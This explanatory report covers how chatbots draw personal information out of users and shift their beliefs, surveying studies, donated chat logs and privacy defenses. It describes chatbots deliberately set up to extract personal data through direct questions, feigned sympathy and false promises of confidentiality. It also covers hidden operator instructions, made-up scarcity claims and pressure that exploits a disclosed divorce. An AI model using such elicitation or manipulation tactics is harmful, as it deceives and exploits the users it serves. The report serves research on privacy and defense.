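# How language models elicit information from people and influence what they believe

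## What eliciting and influencing mean

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces replies in ordinary language. A chatbot is a language model set up to hold a conversation, by text or voice. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known. People use chatbots to look things up, draft letters, ask about symptoms and talk over their worries. In doing so, they tell the chatbot about themselves, their plans and their opinions, and they may come away with new beliefs.

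The number of people involved is very large, though nobody has an exact count. In November 2026 Adam Fry, who leads consumer products at OpenAI, said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion active users (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, 2026). The true number of people is probably somewhat lower because, as OpenAI's own researchers acknowledge, someone with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once (Radar Digital, *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, 2026). Surveys avoid that problem by asking people directly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that about half used chatbots and about a quarter used them daily.

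Looking for information is the most common use of chatbots. In the same survey, 42% of adults said they used chatbots for this, while 20% sought medical advice, 13% got news and 10% looked for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) divides messages into asking (the user wants information), doing (the user wants a piece of work) and expressing (the user shares views or feelings without wanting anything back). Outside work, asking is the largest category, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Users can reveal personal information in all three kinds of message. For example, a request for help with a letter to a landlord can reveal an address, an income and a family quarrel.

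### Operators and system prompts

The person chatting with a model is rarely the only one giving it instructions. An operator is the person or company that deploys a chatbot and decides what it should do. A bank, an airline or a university laboratory can rent access to a model from the company that built it and use it to run a chatbot under its own name. OpenAI is both the builder and the operator of ChatGPT.

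The operator does most of this through a system prompt, which contains standing instructions to the model that the person chatting usually cannot see. It can be one sentence or many pages. It might give the model a name and a tone, rule out certain topics, list products to mention first, or require the model to ask certain questions before answering any.

Each time someone sends a message, the operator's software places the system prompt above the conversation so far, and the model generates a reply to the combined text. The screen displays only the conversation, so a person who receives a recommendation cannot tell whether it reflects the model's general training, a line in the system prompt or something they typed ten minutes earlier. Asking the chatbot reveals little, because it answers under the same instructions, which may include one to keep the rest confidential. Some companies publish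 their system prompts, but many do not.

An experiment can show the difference by keeping the model the same and changing only its instructions. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) did this with five models in *Spontaneous Persuasion*. In one condition they told the model to play a persuasive person and answer as persuasively as it could, and in the other they gave it minimal instructions. A user would have had no label showing which version they were talking to.

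### The two directions

Elicitation is drawing information out of a person through conversation. It is open when the person understands what the question is for, and covert when the question has a purpose they do not know about. Self-disclosure is when the person shares personal information about themselves. Either can occur without the other, because people sometimes ignore questions and sometimes volunteer things no one asked about. For example, someone who wants to know about a rash may begin with their whole medical history.

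Influence goes from the model to the person and takes several forms. Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs or attitudes through communication they are free to reject. Deception means deliberately causing someone to believe something the deceiver believes is false. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgment or exploits weaknesses in it, although philosophers and regulators disagree about its exact boundaries.

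Many definitions of persuasion require intent. Poungpeth and colleagues, for example, describe it as communication "intended to shift beliefs, opinions, or attitudes". This works well for a salesman or a campaign leaflet, but less well for a chatbot that no one has told to persuade anybody. The chatbot may still change the user's mind, and it is unclear whose intention would count. The rest of this report therefore defines persuasion by its effect.

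The audit by Poungpeth and colleagues shows how often the question comes up. They took 40 popular posts from four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of hard subjects, and turned each into an opening question. One model then played the user in one of 15 styles, from argumentative to emotional, while another answered. The team used a further model to check each reply for 40 persuasive techniques. When the answering model had minimal instructions, all but three of 7,657 replies contained at least one technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 comments that people had written under the same posts. The models appealed to logic in 68.9% of their replies, compared with 22.6% of the human comments.

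These numbers are easy to overinterpret because the list of techniques includes encouragement and reasoned argument, and it is hard to give useful advice without at least one of them. The simulated conversations also had no human users, so the audit can't show whether any technique changed anyone's mind. It does show that models use persuasion techniques in ordinary advice without being asked to.

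Records of real use show language models eliciting information and influencing people in the same conversations. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 825,000 exchanges that 300 ChatGPT users donated after requesting their histories from OpenAI under European data protection law. Users revealed some personal data in 35% of conversations. Under the term "steering", the paper also examines replies that end with a follow-up question or a request for more information. Users went along with the steering in 18.3% of exchanges and did not in 24.6%. In the remaining 57.1%, the model had proposed nothing. A closing request for more information can both elicit information and influence the conversation by setting its next topic.

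### A conversation with a travel assistant

To see how eliciting differs from influencing, suppose a booking company uses a system prompt to instruct its travel assistant to find out the customer's budget before quoting a price and to recommend partner hotels first. A customer writes that she would like a week by the sea in Crete in June.

A user is planning a holiday, and the assistant asks her who will be travelling. She replies that she is bringing her children, who are six and nine, and that it will be their first holiday since her divorce. The assistant's question elicits information, and her reply is self-disclosure. The part about the divorce goes well beyond what the assistant asked.

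The next question is about her budget: "How much more than €150 a night would you pay to be right on the beach?" She says she could go to €190. This question elicits information too, because the company now knows the most she will spend. But it has also led her to believe, without stating it, that a room on the beach costs more than €150. If there are good ones at €130, that belief is false.

The question "What did the robber do with his gun?" also asks for one fact, what the robber did, and asserts another, that he had a gun. Linguists call the asserted part a presupposition. It stays in place whatever the answer is: "he pointed it at the clerk", "he dropped it" and "I don't remember" all accept that there was a gun. A witness who saw no gun has to object to the question itself, which people find awkward. "Did the robber have a gun?" leaves the matter open. When witnesses to a robbery without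 a gun are asked a question like the first one, some later remember a gun, and chatbots can also produce such false memories in people.

In the Crete example, the assistant recommends a hotel at €185 a night because it has a shallow pool and a family room with separate beds. This is persuasion because the reasons are relevant to her choice, she can check them, and she can say no. They are still reasons even though the hotel is a partner of the company, but she might weigh them differently if she could read the system prompt. The assistant also used information it had elicited earlier, choosing a hotel priced just under the limit she gave.

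Finally, the assistant writes that only two family rooms are left for those dates. If that is true, it is useful to know. If it is false and the company has instructed the model to add the line to every recommendation, the company is using the chatbot to deceive her. The model may also have generated the false sentence by mistake, in which case she is just as misinformed, but nobody intended it. She sees the same message in all three cases.

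If the assistant had instead written that her children had been through enough this year and deserved the better hotel, it would have been using her remark about the divorce to pressure her. Many people would call that manipulative even if every word were true.

### How researchers measure an effect

Asking people what they think after a conversation does not show whether it changed their beliefs, because they may have held the same beliefs before. Asking both before and after is better, but opinions also change for other reasons, such as new events in the news or people thinking harder about a subject once someone has brought it up.

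The usual remedy is a randomized experiment. Researchers assign people by chance to either the conversation being tested or a comparison group, which might chat about an unrelated subject. This makes the groups alike on average at the start, even in ways nobody thought to measure. Before and after, everyone rates their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100.

Say that 1,000 people rate the statement "The city should charge drivers to enter the centre". Both groups of 500 begin at an average of 48. Those who talk to a chatbot that argues for the charge end at 57, and those who talk to it about pets end at 50. The first group has moved by 9 points, but 2 of these would have come anyway, as the second group shows:

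(57 − 48) − (50 − 48) = 7

The effect is 7 percentage points (pp), which means an average shift of 7 points on the 0–100 scale, not that 7% of people changed their minds. Everybody could have moved by 7 points, or one person in ten could have moved by 70 while the rest stayed put.

The estimate also has a margin of error due to chance. If individual ratings typically lie about 25 points from the average (a standard deviation of 25), the standard error of the difference between two groups of 500 is 25 × √(2/500), or about 1.6 points. The 95% confidence interval extends roughly twice that far on either side of the estimate, from about 4 to about 10. With only 50 people in each group, the interval would run from about −3 to 17, and the experiment could not rule out that the chatbot had no effect. Researchers can narrow the interval by adjusting for each person's first rating, since it predicts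 much of the second.

Studies of elicitation use the same logic but measure what people reveal. If 30% of people who use one version of a chatbot reveal their home town, and 42% of those who use another version do, the effect is 12 percentage points. Here, the points do refer to shares of people.

The measured effect of a persuasive conversation depends on what the comparison group does. Comparing the conversation with an unrelated chat measures its full effect, while comparing it with an article that makes the same case measures only what the conversation adds beyond the article, which may be much less. Similar chatbots can therefore show effects of 10 points in one experiment and 3 in another without the results being contradictory.

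### What a short online experiment can show

An experiment of this kind can show that a particular conversation caused a particular average change among the participants, which surveys and chat records can't show by themselves. It is harder to tell whether the result would hold in ordinary life. Participants are usually paid to finish the conversation, whereas at home they could stop at any time. They know that researchers are watching. They hear one side for about ten minutes, without the opposing views they would normally get from friends and newspapers. Unless the researchers follow up weeks later, they can't tell whether the change lasted or whether anyone acted on it.

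The captive and attentive audience in these experiments probably makes the measured effect larger than it would be elsewhere, but a single session with an unfamiliar chatbot may understate the effect of consulting the same one every day for two years. Poungpeth and colleagues also object that most experiments test models instructed to persuade, while most people go to a chatbot for information or advice.

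Donated records fill part of the gap. Karnam and colleagues collected conversations that users donated after having them, so the users had not been performing for researchers. These conversations averaged six exchanges, compared with 2.6 among the heaviest users of WildChat, a public collection whose users knew in advance that others would read what they wrote. Being watched may not fully explain the difference, since different services attract different people.

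But the records have no comparison group. Karnam and colleagues found that the share of conversations in which users followed at least one of the model's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%, with a marked increase after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The new model may have caused the rise, but so may a change in what the same users asked ChatGPT about, which by then included more health and less programming. The labels are also imperfect, because GPT-4o assigned them and matched human judgment on steering in 75% of the cases checked. All 300 donors were regular users with at least 100 conversations each, so the sample excludes people who tried a chatbot briefly and stopped.

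## How chatbots get people to reveal personal information

People confided in computer programs long before language models existed. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords and turning the user's sentences into questions. If someone typed that they were unhappy, ELIZA might ask how long they had been unhappy. The program did not understand the words, but Weizenbaum later recalled that a secretary who had watched him work on it for months began typing to it and, after a few exchanges, asked him to leave the room.

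ELIZA offered nothing about itself. In *Intimate Exchanges* (2000), Youngme Moon, a marketing researcher at Harvard, tested whether people would reveal more to a computer that did. In one version of the interview, the computer only asked questions. In another, it first made a remark about itself. For example, it said that few users needed its full speed, so it rarely got used to its full potential, and then asked about the participant's biggest disappointment in life. People gave more intimate answers to this version, especially when the questions moved gradually from trivial to personal. Psychologists call this reciprocity. When one person confides something, the other usually feels they should confide something back, and Moon's participants responded to the computer in the same way.

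Gale Lucas and colleagues found another reason in *It's Only a Computer* (2014). Their participants answered personal questions from a virtual interviewer, an animated figure on a screen. The researchers told some participants that a person was operating the figure and others that it was automated. Those who believed it was automated reported less fear of revealing things about themselves, tried less hard to make a good impression and showed sadness more intensely. This suggests that people hold back partly because they expect a human listener to judge them.

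A modern chatbot can benefit from both effects, because it replies like a sympathetic person but people know that it isn't one. In its review of later research, *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) lists a sense of anonymity, a non-judgmental style and apparent empathy among the things that encourage disclosure. It also mentions convenience, since pasting in a whole document is easier than removing the private parts first. The sense of anonymity can be misleading, because the company running the chatbot usually stores the conversation.

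### What people tell ordinary chatbots

Chatbots can receive a lot of personal information without being instructed to collect it. In the ChatGPT histories that Karnam and colleagues analyzed, 22% of exchanges contained some. The most common types were locations (12.9%), information about family and friends (12.8%), health (11.7%), business or projects (11.5%), and personal views and feelings (10.7%). The paper describes these as shares of all exchanges, but they add up to almost 60%, far more than 22%. Either many messages contained several types, or the shares refer only to messages that disclosed something, but the ranking is the same in both cases.

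People revealed personal data in more than 35% of exchanges when they treated ChatGPT as a companion, chatting socially or looking for comfort, compared with 18–20% when they used it as an adviser or assistant. But companion use made up only 14.2% of exchanges. Multiplying each use's disclosure rate by its share of exchanges suggests that about three-quarters of the exchanges with personal data came from ordinary advice and tasks. More than half of the conversations about job searches and emails contained personal data, about the same proportion as conversations about health.

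The share of participants who revealed personal data also rose, from 60–70% early in the records to over 90% later. Growing trust may explain this, but so may the shift in topics toward health.

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) found an even higher rate in a larger collection of 1.24 million messages donated by ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Of these, 34.5% contained personal information, using a broad list of 20 categories that included habits and hobbies. A quarter of the messages with personal information concerned work or education, while only 1.5% stated an age and 0.3% a gender. About 8,000 contained account credentials. On average, participants had sent 52% of their revealing messages by the halfway point of their history, so they did not become much more careful over time.

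People's habits with chatbots differ somewhat from their privacy worries. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, in *From Awareness to Practice* (2026), surveyed 267 US chatbot users, recruited mostly through social media and acquaintances. Few read privacy policies. Most were reluctant to share credit card numbers, Social Security numbers and phone numbers, but more willing to share preferences and details about relationships. Personal details such as a medical history can't be replaced the way a bank card can, although they seem less dangerous to share.

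Memory adds to what an ordinary chatbot learns about its users. ChatGPT, for instance, saves a note about the user when it rates something as useful for later conversations, according to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026). *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) tested how memory changes what people say by having a language model play 300 users, each with 24 personal attributes taken from a US census respondent. Each simulated user went through 80 sessions with a support chatbot twice, once with memory and once without. The chatbot had no instructions to collect information.

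Users revealed about the same amount of information to the chatbot with and without memory in the first session, when the memory was still empty, and in their opening messages in later sessions. After the chatbot replied in those later sessions, users revealed an exact personal fact in 18.5% of messages with memory and 12.1% without it.

The chatbot caused this mostly by taking earlier information for granted. Suppose a man mentions that his shifts have changed. Weeks later he asks for recipes, and the chatbot suggests some that suit night work. He replies that they'll be handy on the ward, so the record now includes where he works. As with the question about the robber's gun, the easiest response is to accept the presupposition and carry on. When the researchers removed mentions of earlier information from the chatbot's replies, the number of attributes that a model could newly infer over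 ten sessions fell from 96 to 58 per 1,000.

Simulated users may be more cooperative than real ones. But Kaneko and colleagues also ran a pilot with eight people, and a model inferred more new attributes about each of them with memory on than with it off.

### A trial of chatbots that ask on purpose

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when an operator sets up a chatbot to collect personal data. The researchers combined four strategies with three models to make 12 chatbots and randomly assigned each participant to one. They kept 502 of the 600 participants, excluding those who failed attention checks, barely used the chatbot or gave the same answer to everything.

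Participants knew only that the study was about their experience with a chatbot. They could talk about anything they liked, and afterwards filled in a questionnaire about trust and privacy. The researchers then explained the real purpose and let participants withdraw their data.

The team counted disclosures with a program that searches text for 103 categories of personal information, from names and hobbies to bank details. Each item it found in a conversation counted as one data point. As a check, a researcher labeled 60 conversations by hand, and these labels agreed well with the program's (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

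| Chatbot | What it did | Personal data collected | Trust | People with confirmed false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Chatted normally | Least, mostly close to zero | Baseline | 3 |
| Direct | Asked openly for personal data | Most, level with user-benefit | Lower than benign and reciprocal | 16 |
| User-benefit | Helped with the request, then asked | Most, level with direct | Lower than benign | 17 |
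| Reciprocal | Helped, sympathized, told short stories about other people and promised confidentiality, while also asking | More than benign, less than the other two | No significant difference from benign | 4 |

The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected the most data. The researchers had predicted that the user-benefit chatbot would collect the most, but the difference between the two was not significant. One reason may be that they behaved alike. The direct chatbot helped people before asking for data in 54% of its conversations, although nobody had told it to.

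Both of these chatbots annoyed participants, who felt that the chatbots asked for too much and that the questions had little to do with the conversation. One person who had asked for career advice wondered why the chatbot asked for a name and age instead of skills. Participants objected to the questions as too personal in about a third of conversations with the direct chatbot and a fifth of those with the user-benefit one. No one made this objection to the reciprocal chatbot, though a few found its stories about other people's experiences fake.

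Many participants protected themselves by giving false answers. The researchers compared participants' answers with their profiles on the recruitment website and confirmed that 40 people had given the chatbots false information. Of these, 33 had talked to the direct or user-benefit chatbot and only four to the reciprocal one. Users of the reciprocal chatbot were no more likely to report giving false data than users of the benign one.

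The paper's abstract calls the social strategies "the most effective while minimizing perceived risks". "Effective" here means that the reciprocal chatbot combined a substantial amount of data with high trust and few false answers, though it did not collect the most data. The paper later describes such chatbots as collecting "less but more truthful data". Whether the reciprocal chatbot obtained more true facts in total is unknown, because the study counts false answers along with true ones.

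The best strategy for someone collecting data therefore depends on what they want. Direct questions would suit someone who wants many rough profiles. A fraudster who needs the person to come back would probably do better with sympathy, although the trial lasted only one session and so didn't test this.

#### The comparison with a web form

Companies already collect personal data through forms, so Zhan and colleagues also tested a form. They offered 50 more people an optional form before a supposed chat, promising a more personal experience in return. Only 12 people (24%) filled in any of it. Three of them completed every field, and all three gave false information.

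The team compared them with people who had talked to the user-benefit and reciprocal chatbots running on the largest model. With the user-benefit chatbot, 39 of 40 people (97.5%) disclosed something, and people answered 84% of the personal questions. With the reciprocal chatbot, the figures were 40 of 43 (93%) and 88%. Answers to both were often detailed. One person who wanted honeymoon advice described how the couple had met at 16 and how a parent still opposed the marriage. The most anyone wrote in the form's open box was a line about loving family and reading.

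This comparison is less rigorous than the main trial because people were not randomly assigned to the form. The form also had a button for skipping everything, whereas people in the chatbot groups had to hold a conversation to take part. In those conversations, a passing remark about a hobby counted as disclosure. These differences probably don't explain a gap of around 70 percentage points, but they make its exact size hard to interpret.

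#### Larger models and the limits of the trial

The largest model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), collected more personal information than the 8-billion version or Mistral's 7-billion model. It gave livelier replies and often asked several questions at once. Participants noticed that it asked for a lot, but they did not rate it as riskier or less trustworthy. Mistral's model tended to stop asking after the first few rounds. The fairest test of size is between the two Llama versions, because Mistral's model comes from a different company. The evidence that the larger Llama collected more than the smaller one is modest (p = 0.04).

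The participants were experienced online workers who received $4 for about 20 minutes, and their trust in a university study may have made them more open than they would be elsewhere. But they had no pressing problem to solve, which may be why they told the benign chatbot almost nothing, while real ChatGPT users often reveal personal data. So the trial probably overstates how much a chatbot's questions add to what people would have revealed anyway.

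The trial used models from 2024, and today's are far more capable. The weakest model collected the least personal information, partly because it lost track of its instructions, and operators can't assume that such failures still protect people. Researchers also use some of the same techniques openly, in interviews that people have agreed to.

### Working out what people did not say

People can reveal personal facts, such as their age or city, without stating them. Working out these unstated facts is called attribute inference. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero et al., 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" at a junction. The commuter never names a city, but GPT-4 identified it as Melbourne, where drivers at some junctions turn right from the left lane.

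Clues can also reveal more in combination. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) discusses a writer who mentions traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout, a mall that was crowded before Maghrib (the Muslim sunset prayer), and the price of karak, a spiced tea. The writer also remembers watching the 2010 Asian Games after school. The first three remarks point to Doha. The memory of the Games suggests that the writer is about 28 to 33, the current age of someone who was at secondary school in 2010.

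Staab and colleagues tested how well nine models could infer eight personal attributes, including age, income and place of birth, from 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right about 95% of the time. It was also about 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster than human readers.

The researchers did not know the Reddit users, so they checked the models' guesses against attributes they had worked out themselves by reading each profile, sometimes with a web search. The 85% therefore measures how often a model agreed with a careful human reader on facts that such a reader could find. A model's accuracy on a random person may differ, because that person's comments might contain no useful clues.

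Zaman and Garimella's inference test avoids this problem because their 1,057 users stated their own age and country. It is the closest recent test to the Reddit study on real chatbot records, though not a direct repetition. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which people described themselves, then used Llama 3.3, a model anyone can download, to infer three attributes from the rest. They report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and rise when a model finds more members of each group and wrongly assigns fewer other people to it.

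| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest group | Simpler statistical program | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age group | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The language model was good at guessing people's countries, fairly good at gender, and hardly better than the simpler program at age. Some of its success with countries is less impressive because Brazilians often wrote in Portuguese. The paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers removed place names. If they did not, some of the clues were quite obvious. For most people whose country or gender the model guessed correctly, the first 5% of their messages was enough.

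The mistakes followed stereotypes. The model often took technical questions as a sign that the user was a man, so it recognized only half of the women. It also took fluent English or technical skill as a sign of living in the United States or Britain, and it missed almost half of the Pakistani users. It recognized none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six newer models, found that they have similar trouble when a writer's style doesn't fit their age. A company that relies on such guesses will misjudge some people, who have no easy way to find out.

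Models can also infer what matters to someone. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, asked 20 people to text a chatbot for a month and then showed them what a model had concluded about their values. The model's answers to a standard values questionnaire agreed moderately with their own, but it overestimated how much they cared about independence and underestimated how much they cared about tradition. Thirteen of the 20 left convinced that AI could understand human values. This is weak evidence that the model was accurate, since people often accept a flattering or vague description of themselves, but it suggests that a chatbot could win trust by appearing to understand someone.

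#### How harmless answers identify a person

Suppose that over several weeks a woman tells a chatbot that the ferry to her town is late again, that she has just returned from maternity leave, and that she turned 34 on Tuesday. Most people wouldn't worry about sharing any of these details.

If the ferry identifies a town of 50,000 people, about 25,000 of them are female. If their ages are spread evenly over 80 years, about 310 are 34 years old. The date of the message also gives her exact date of birth. Over 80 years there are about 80 × 365 = 29,200 possible dates, so the average number of women and girls per date is:

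25,000 ÷ 29,200 ≈ 0.86

That is fewer than one, but she may not be the only match, because some dates have two or three people and others have none. If dates of birth are randomly distributed, there is about a 42% chance that none of the other 24,999 people shares hers, and about a 95% chance that at most two do. One more detail, such as her job, would usually be enough to identify her.

To identify her by name, someone would still need a list that contains birth dates, such as some US voter records. This step is realistic. Staab and colleagues cite earlier work by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showing that place, gender and date of birth are enough to single out about half of the US population.

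Once someone knows a person's name, a language model can do much of the research into that person. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that starts from a few identifying details, typically a name and an employer or university, and searches public websites. The agent compiled a profile in under 10 minutes for less than $3, and over 90% of the facts were correct. Much of this information was already public, but until recently few people would have spent hours gathering it about a stranger.

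### What happens to the information

Companies that run chatbots may use conversations to train their next models. OpenAI does this by default with ChatGPT conversations, and Hadi Nezhad and colleagues cite research showing that users have trouble finding or using the setting that turns it off. Models sometimes memorize passages from their training data and reproduce them later, which can expose personal information. In South Korea, users accused the chatbot Lee Luda of revealing addresses and bank details from the private messages its developer had used to train it. Conversations can also be exposed by accident, as in 2023, when a sharing feature caused conversations with Google's chatbot Bard to appear in search results.

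Operators can also share users' information with others. According to Zhan and colleagues, OpenAI's store offered more than three million custom chatbots made by other people and companies, some of which could send what users typed to outside services. A person may trust OpenAI and know nothing about whoever made the chatbot they are using.

Advertising gives companies a commercial reason to keep and analyze conversations. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's chats with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they see, so someone who discusses hiking may later see advertisements for boots. Advertisers can also target people by an age or income they never mentioned, if it can be inferred from their chats. In Zaman and Garimella's tests on 212 Indian users, ChatGPT histories were about as revealing as search histories. ChatGPT histories revealed more about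 age, education and voting preference, while Google and YouTube searches revealed more about gender, religion and income. An operator can also hide advertising in the chatbot's replies, which raises the separate question of manipulation.

Criminals use personal details more directly. In a romance-baiting scam, a fraudster befriends or courts someone by text for weeks, then proposes a fake investment, usually in cryptocurrency. What victims say about their loneliness, savings and family helps the fraudster decide whom to pursue and how much to ask for.

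There is good evidence that people running these scams already use language models. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned a group of accounts, apparently based in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to translate and write messages for the scams. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gilad Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of the business and found that scam organizations widely used language models. In their small week-long experiment, 46% of participants complied with a request from a language model, compared with 18% for human operators. The fraudsters in these cases got the details directly from victims and did not need anyone's ChatGPT history.

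### What protects people

People can protect card numbers and passwords by not typing them, because a model can't infer them otherwise. Saying less is a weaker defense for age, location or occupation, which people reveal through ordinary requests. Giving false answers has the same weakness, because someone who invents a name may still describe their real job and town.

Even refusing to answer can reveal information. In the simulations by Kaneko and colleagues, users without health insurance declined to discuss insurance 14 percentage points more often than insured users. After a refusal, the model's next guess shifted by 33 points toward "not covered". Correcting a wrong guess also reveals the true answer.

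Warnings may help people notice what they are sharing. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues built a panel that appeared when someone tried to send a message containing a name, address or similar detail, and let them remove the detail, make it vaguer or replace it with a fake one. Ten computer science students did office and study tasks without the panel and then, a few days later, with it. Without it, they concentrated on the tasks and showed little concern for privacy. With it, they took more steps to protect the information, including some by hand. But everyone used the panel in the second session, so practice may have contributed, and a study of ten computer science students can't show how the general public would react. The researchers also designed the panel not to flag health or financial details.

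Software that removes names and places has a similar gap. Staab and colleagues found that models could still infer many attributes from text cleaned by a leading anonymization tool, because the tool left in local phrases and other subtle clues. Newer methods do better by targeting the clues that models rely on. One, described in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026), reduced the accuracy of such guesses to below 5% on open models. These methods could help people who post on public forums, but they are harder to apply to a chatbot, which may need the same details to give a useful answer.

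Kaneko and colleagues found that strictly filtering what users said reduced how much a model could infer, but also removed most of the benefit of having a memory. A short instruction telling the chatbot not to state or presuppose personal attributes worked better, and users didn't have to do anything. It reduced the amount a model could infer to about the level of a chatbot without memory, and the replies kept most of their quality.

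That solution depends on the operator, who may want the data. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend that companies with chatbot stores audit the chatbots they host, though they did not test whether audits would catch chatbots like theirs. European data protection law lets people see the data a company holds about them, while the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that even in Europe, people have much weaker rights over what a company infers about them than over what they told it.

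## How AI interviewers choose questions and change the answers

A chatbot can also question people who have agreed to it, as in a research interview. Participants know what their answers are for and usually know that a machine is asking, so they can consider the purpose when deciding what to share.

Researchers are interested in AI interviewers because language models make it affordable to ask thousands of people follow-up questions. A survey can reach that many people, but it asks everyone the same questions and often offers a fixed list of answers. A human interviewer can ask what someone meant by calling a policy unfair, but few research teams can afford to do that with thousands of people. A language model still has to choose what to ask next, and for some conversations there is an exact way to compare the possible questions.

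### What a question is worth

Suppose a repair company's chatbot is trying to find out what is wrong with a washing machine. There are eight possible faults, all equally likely. Entropy measures the uncertainty. To calculate it, multiply the probability p of each possibility by log₂ p, add up the results and reverse the sign:

H = −Σ p log₂ p = −8 × (1/8 × log₂ 1/8) = 3 bits

Three bits means that three yes/no questions are enough to find the fault, provided that each one cuts the list in half.

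"Does the drum turn?" might be such a question. If the answer is yes for four of the faults and no for the other four, either answer leaves four possibilities and reduces the uncertainty from 3 bits to 2.

"Is the door seal torn?" picks out a single fault. There is a 1 in 8 chance that the answer is yes, which solves the problem and leaves 0 bits. There is a 7 in 8 chance that the answer is no, which leaves seven possibilities, or log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits. On average, the uncertainty that remains is:

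(1/8 × 0) + (7/8 × 2.81) ≈ 2.46 bits

The question's expected information gain is therefore about 3 − 2.46 = 0.54 bits. This is the entropy before the question minus the average entropy after it, with each answer weighted by its probability. Asking about the seal could end the conversation at once, but it usually rules out only one fault.

The calculation so far assumes that people answer correctly. If the owner gives the wrong answer about the drum one time in ten, a "yes" leaves each of the four faults that fit with a probability of 22.5% and each of the other four with 2.5% instead of zero. The expected gain falls from 1 bit to about 0.53, slightly less than a reliable answer about the seal would provide. An interviewer therefore needs questions that people can answer correctly and that divide the possibilities evenly.

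### How language models approximate the calculation

Most conversations don't come with a list of possibilities or their probabilities. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) had the language model supply both. They tested this on 20 Questions, in which a player tries to identify something, such as a celebrity, by asking yes/no questions. At each turn, the model proposes a varied list of celebrities, and the system removes those who conflict with earlier answers. The model then drafts several questions and estimates how likely each answer would be for every celebrity still on the list. From these estimates, a program calculates each question's expected information gain and selects the question with the highest.

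The paper illustrates this with a player who already knows that the celebrity is a man born in the 20th century. Asking whether he was born in the 19th century gains no information. Asking whether he is European gains about 0.80 bits. Asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal gains only 0.01 bits, although the answer is almost as hard to predict. That answer would be just as hard to predict if the player knew who the man was, so it provides almost no information about his identity.

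When the researchers simply told GPT-4o to ask informative questions, it identified 45 of 100 animals. With the calculation, it identified 93. When GPT-4o picked from the same drafted questions without the calculation, it identified 70. Leaving out the step that removes animals ruled out by earlier answers reduced the score to 25, so much of the difficulty was in keeping track of which animals remained. Language models answered the questions in these games, and real people may be less consistent.

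*CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lowers the probability of possibilities that conflict with an answer instead of eliminating them, because answers can be ambiguous. The system also looks two questions ahead, since a question that reveals little by itself can set up a better one. In murder mysteries with five suspects, it found the culprit 46.0% of the time, compared with 27.6% for a model that chose questions without this method and 20% for random guessing.

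The researchers then changed an older method, which deletes possibilities outright, so that it lowers their probabilities instead and stops at 80% confidence. Its success rate in 20 Questions rose from 60.4% to 90.1%, but the average game went from about 7 questions to 13. The extra questions might be acceptable in a game, but someone who wants help with a broken washing machine could well give up before reaching the end.

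A model can also learn to ask good questions without doing the calculation at every turn. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained a small model to imitate a program that chose questions by expected information gain. In one task, the model asked a simulated user to compare ten pairs of films and then recommended a new film. Training raised its recommendations, on average, from the middle of the user's own ranking to the top tenth. The skill did not carry over to a kind of task the model had not practised.

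#### Asking people about their preferences

Human preferences are harder to list than animals or murderers. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) leaves out the calculation. The researchers told GPT-4 what it needed to find out, showed it the conversation so far and asked it for an informative question that was easy to answer. The study had 388 participants and covered three subjects: which online articles people wanted to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what counts as a valid email address. After five minutes of questions, GPT-4 predicted how each person would judge new cases.

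In all three subjects, yes/no questions led to better predictions than a paragraph people wrote about their own preferences, though the difference was not statistically significant for the bread. This may be partly because people don't know their own rules until they see a case. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu. People also tended to find answering questions less tiring than writing the paragraph.

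### Interviewing by general instructions

Expected information gain is less useful when researchers don't know the possible answers, which is often why they want an interview. Most AI interviewers therefore follow general instructions, much as a newly trained human interviewer would.

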